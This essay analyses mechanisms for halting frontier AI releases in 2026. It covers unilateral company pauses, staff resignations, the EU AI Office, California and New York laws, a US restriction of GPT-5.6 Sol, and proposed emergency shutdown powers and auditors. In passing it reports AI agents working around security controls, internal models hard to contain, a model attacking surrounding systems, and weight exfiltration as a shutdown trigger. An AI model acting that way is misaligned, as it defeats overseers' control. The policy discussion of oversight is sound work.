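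RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on the case against stopping alone. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But this leaves out the possibility that one company's stop persuades the others to slow down. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95% (another invented figure), Anthropic can work out how likely the others must be to follow before stopping becomes the better choice:

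| Chance of a good outcome if only rivals continue | How likely rivals must be to follow |
|---|---|
| 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 78% | 12% |

Whether a company should stop a release depends mainly on how much safer it thinks it is than its rivals. If it thinks it is much safer, stopping makes sense only if the others are more likely than not to follow. If it thinks the difference is small, a one-in-eight chance is enough. Most companies probably overestimate their own carefulness, and the people who make this judgement at Anthropic gain money and influence when the company stays ahead.

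*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, which would mean that careful behaviour by one company, or even one country, cannot be enough.

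Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can encourage better practices from second place, and that by staying in front it also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees, conceding in the essay that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that the strategy works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

I think the argument against one company stopping permanently on its own is reasonable, but companies apply it too broadly when they use it against short delays. A company that waits six weeks can still compete. If it announces what it is waiting for, its rivals also have to explain why they aren't waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some work in the summer of 2026, mostly because both had incidents, but this suggests that a company that pauses won't always be alone.

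### Greenblatt's prediction

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. By "high-assurance", Greenblatt meant a thorough argument that the company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt argued that if AI automates research within a few years, the science needed for such an argument probably won't be ready. A company that insisted on one would have to slow down enormously, and Greenblatt did not expect any company to do that while its rivals kept going. Greenblatt therefore concluded that people who want to reduce the risk should not plan on companies meeting this standard.

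So far this looks right. Progress has been fast, and OpenAI released Astra at the Critical tier for cybersecurity without publishing a full safety case. The delays in 2026 lasted weeks, but Lifland thinks the problem will take years to solve.

Greenblatt's prediction still allows for companies giving up revenue for safety, and in 2026 they sometimes did. A weaker safety argument can also be useful. METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning about automated research found real errors, even though the report was far from high-assurance. The danger is that a company will present a modest argument, or a six-week delay, as if it met the higher standard.

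### Resignations and staff doubts

Several employees who had lost confidence in their companies' decisions left in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

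A warning from someone who gives up a well-paid job and perhaps some shares to issue it is more credible than an anonymous complaint. Still, a few resignations do not show that a particular release was unsafe, and people who stay may have equally good reasons. Resignations also remove people who might object to a release. This is the main drawback of the advice of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who in October urged safety-minded staff to quit the frontier companies. If each of ten safety researchers has an independent 20% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If five of them leave, it falls to 67%.

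In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. A similar threat over a dangerous release might be more effective than any formal veto, because a developer can't easily replace several hundred researchers. It would be hard to organize, though, because staff would have to agree with one another, and those who own shares would be acting against their own financial interests.

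On 24 November, six days before Amodei announced the delay, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones, and internal tests had shown that they were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. The report relied on insiders' accounts, so it doesn't show how many people held each view, but it fits with both companies' decisions to slow down that autumn.

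Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer that never released its strongest model could still use it to build the next one without needing a release decision. The OpenAI committee's explicit power to halt releases might then never apply to the most dangerous models.

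## Stop powers held by governments

A government can stop a release without persuading the company's managers or directors. Since August 2026, the European Union has had a written power to withdraw a model, but does not appear to have used that power by early December. The US government had no law designed for this purpose, yet in June it restricted models from two companies within two weeks.

### The European Union

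The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for those whose models pose a "systemic risk". Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

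The safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer sets measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and specifies which risks it will accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer chooses its own risk tolerance but must do so in advance, so it can't adjust it just before a release. The developer is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

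The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could come to apply often, because few people can do this work.

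According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting the model on the market. The developer has to explain in the report why the remaining risks are acceptable, so the report resembles a safety case. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the developer can launch the model before the office's staff have finished reading it.

The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, which the office is part of, says the office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

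Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* says that the Commission "may request" these measures, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, and its new model raises sales by 10%. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while withdrawing the model from Europe would cost about $1 billion a year in lost sales. The fine would therefore cost the company more than complying, unless the withdrawal lasted more than 18 months.

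The process may be too slow for an emergency. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The Commission says its first choice is less formal "technical compliance dialogues", and that in this respect "nothing changes in August". Dialogue is a sensible way to deal with an unclear report, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after suspecting it was Critical.

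An EU withdrawal also applies only to the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its American offices.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also summarize for the office any catastrophic risks they find from using their models internally. The state can therefore learn about a model before its release, but no official can block the release.

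Lawmakers had considered stronger rules. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. An early version of SB 53 included independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

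The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. In the example above, the new model earns that much extra revenue in under two hours. The rule also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because it is hard to prove that they have broken one.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions while the state checks their claims. This was a reasonable start in 2025, when most evidence about severe risks was hypothetical. Singer and the other writers accept that California now needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

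New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, but it can't veto releases either.

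Both states can still sue a developer after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The case may make other developers more careful, but California filed it about four months after the attack.

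### The restriction of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were still working out the details when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 Sol later that month.

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited Sol to about 20 customers. The Associated Press (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product...*, ABC News, 2026) and Constantin (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, 2026) reported that the administration had approved the customers, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Quartz called the result a "government-curated access list" and noted that it went beyond the voluntary review.

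OpenAI complied with the request but said that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Export controls had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

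The government lifted the restriction by 8 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

The episode lasted less than two weeks, which suggests that a government can review a model without delaying it for long. But officials had not yet finished writing a standard, so outsiders could not check the decision against one. Sol passed the review but was not safe in every respect, since it often attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's later tests. The government had been worried about what Sol could help people do, and it is unclear whether its testers looked for such misbehaviour.

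### California's recommendations of November 2026

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should update its AI safety laws and how it could shut down dangerous models. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had worked around security controls.

California released its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The deadline for reporting most safety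 incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

The emergency order would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch...* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, reprinted from CalMatters). Newsweek reports that California has several layers of intervention in mind rather than a single off switch. For example, an official might first order a company to cut a model's internet access, then to suspend certain users, and only then to take the model offline.

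Companies would have to build and practise these steps beforehand. In June, Anthropic had to cut off every user of two models because it had no way to exclude only foreign nationals. The recommendation that developers demonstrate an emergency shutdown is therefore useful even if the state never orders one.

California's plan is less clear about what counts as an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes this criticism of both the plan and the SAFE AI Act, an outline that three members of Congress released the next day. The federal outline would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but its summary doesn't specify what evidence would show such a danger. A law could list some triggers, such as a model copying its weights outside the developer's systems, or an attack on outsiders that the developer hasn't stopped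 within an hour. Officials would still need discretion for unforeseen cases.

California may also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. This power could matter more than the shutdown order because it would cover work inside a company, including on models the company never plans to sell. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would let the state see whether they were approaching the cap.

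None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom is leaving office, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

### Private verification bodies

California wants licensed private bodies to do most of the checking. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, proposed a similar scheme in 2019 with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Governments would set goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find good ways of meeting those goals.

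Newsom has already signed two laws that create part of this system. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. SB 813 lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for risk. CalMatters' *SB 813* summarizes an earlier draft of the bill, which gave the agency until January 2028 to act, and Newsom has told officials to move faster. The November recommendations would make independent checks mandatory.

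An auditor that depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The recommendations suggest that state officials could assign the auditors. If one of five auditors is known to be lenient, every developer can choose that one, but random assignment would give it only a fifth of the work. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise.

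Another proposal would work against this by having the state fund a public computing service through a surcharge on auditors' fees, which would tax the most thorough audits the most. A charge based on a developer's revenue would raise the same money without giving anyone a reason to want a cheaper audit.

These bodies would not have a veto. An auditor could report that a safeguard had failed, but the state would have to decide whether to order a shutdown. The law should therefore specify who must read the report and how soon they must respond. Otherwise, a developer could release the model before officials had read the warning.

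### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would apply to frontier developers across the United States. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Unlike a delay in release, the waiting period slows the development of later models. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 90 days and needs each one to develop the next. A 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to 150 days, reducing output from about four new models a year to 2.4. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, the company could still produce about 3.5. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

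Someone would also have to check that the company was really waiting, because customers can't see what its researchers use. The evaluators inside the company could do this if the law gave them access to usage records and let them report directly to the regulator. Anthropic can currently require redactions in what METR's embedded staff publish, so the law would also need to prevent the company from editing reports to the government.

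A proposed California ballot measure comes closer to licensing. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, it would create a commission that certifies frontier companies each year and can revoke their certificates. In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay a planned expansion of a model's capabilities.

| | What the developer must produce | Who checks | Power over release | Power to withdraw |
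|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk tiers and a Model Report | The AI Office and outside evaluators | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict sales | Yes, backed by fines |
| California, SB 53 | A public framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | State officials | None | None |
| New York, from 2027 | Public safety protocols and incident reports | A new state office | None | None |
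| US government, June 2026 | Early access to the model | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Used by request for GPT-5.6 Sol | Used through export controls for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| California's recommendations | Evidence of meeting state standards and a tested shutdown plan | Licensed auditors | A possible cap on recursive self-improvement | Emergency shutdown orders |

### Approval before release or intervention afterwards

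Under American drug law, a company can usually start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. But to sell the drug, it needs the agency's approval, which typically takes most of a year.

Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency objected. In 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, which was already a popular sedative in Europe. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the company had to submit more and the 60 days restarted. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer could have let the deadline pass. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans in loosely run trials, which is a reason to watch "limited previews"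 of AI models too.

A regulator that approves a system still needs the power to stop it later. American nuclear plants need a licence to operate, but the regulator also keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut them down. In 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, which no review of the reactor's design could have revealed.

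A year-long approval process would not suit frontier models. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, so a ten-month review of the June version would have ended in April 2027, after two newer versions were out. Reviewers of AI models also have less evidence than drug reviewers, who assess a fixed chemical formula and can use trials to measure whether patients recover. Users keep finding new ways to get more capability out of a model.

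A short review might still be worth its cost for the most dangerous models. Suppose each day of delay costs $14 million in lost sales, so a 30-day review costs $420 million. If one release in 20 is dangerous and review always catches it, catching each dangerous release costs $8.4 billion. Requiring approval before release would then be better than relying on withdrawal if a dangerous model could do more than $8.4 billion in damage before the government withdrew it. That threshold is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but far above the likely damage from most models.

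Governments should probably require approval for models in the highest risk tiers and rely on a power to intervene for the rest. They should also require approval before a developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, since nobody can withdraw the weights later. The thalidomide case suggests that approval should not be automatic when the review deadline passes.

### Capture, expertise and rivals abroad

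David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable because a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up can't. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does, or by basing the rules on what a model can do.

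People also move between the companies and the institutions that write or study the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and responded to California's recommendations on the company's behalf. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. This doesn't make the report wrong, but a state that relies on a small group of experts should publish their conflicts of interest and limit how soon regulators can join the companies they oversee.

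A government can also use a stop power against a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Trump administration when it had to withdraw Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in the field believed there was "any factual basis" for the government's action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks that other public models didn't share. The government may have had evidence Stamos hadn't seen. A requirement to give a court written reasons within a few days would have helped settle the matter, and a judge could read secret evidence in private.

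Governments lack experts. During the Sol review, OpenAI had to send its own staff to Washington. Those staff know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Private verification bodies would help. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Governments still need enough experts of their own to recognise a bad audit, or they could end up in the position NASA was in with Starliner.

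Stamos also argued that the restrictions on Fable would help China in its race with the United States. This objection is strongest against long, open-ended stops and rules that keep useful tools from defenders. A 30-day review before release doesn't stop a company from developing its next model. The review also applies equally to foreign companies if the law covers every model on sale in the country, as the EU's does. China itself has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, though its checks have focused on prohibited content.

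The objection is harder to answer for Amodei's waiting period, which would slow American research directly. If Chinese companies didn't wait, a 60-day delay in every cycle could use up a lead of several months within a year. Amodei's proposal would therefore be much easier to sustain with an international agreement. Any American law should specify what the government would do if another country refused to join.
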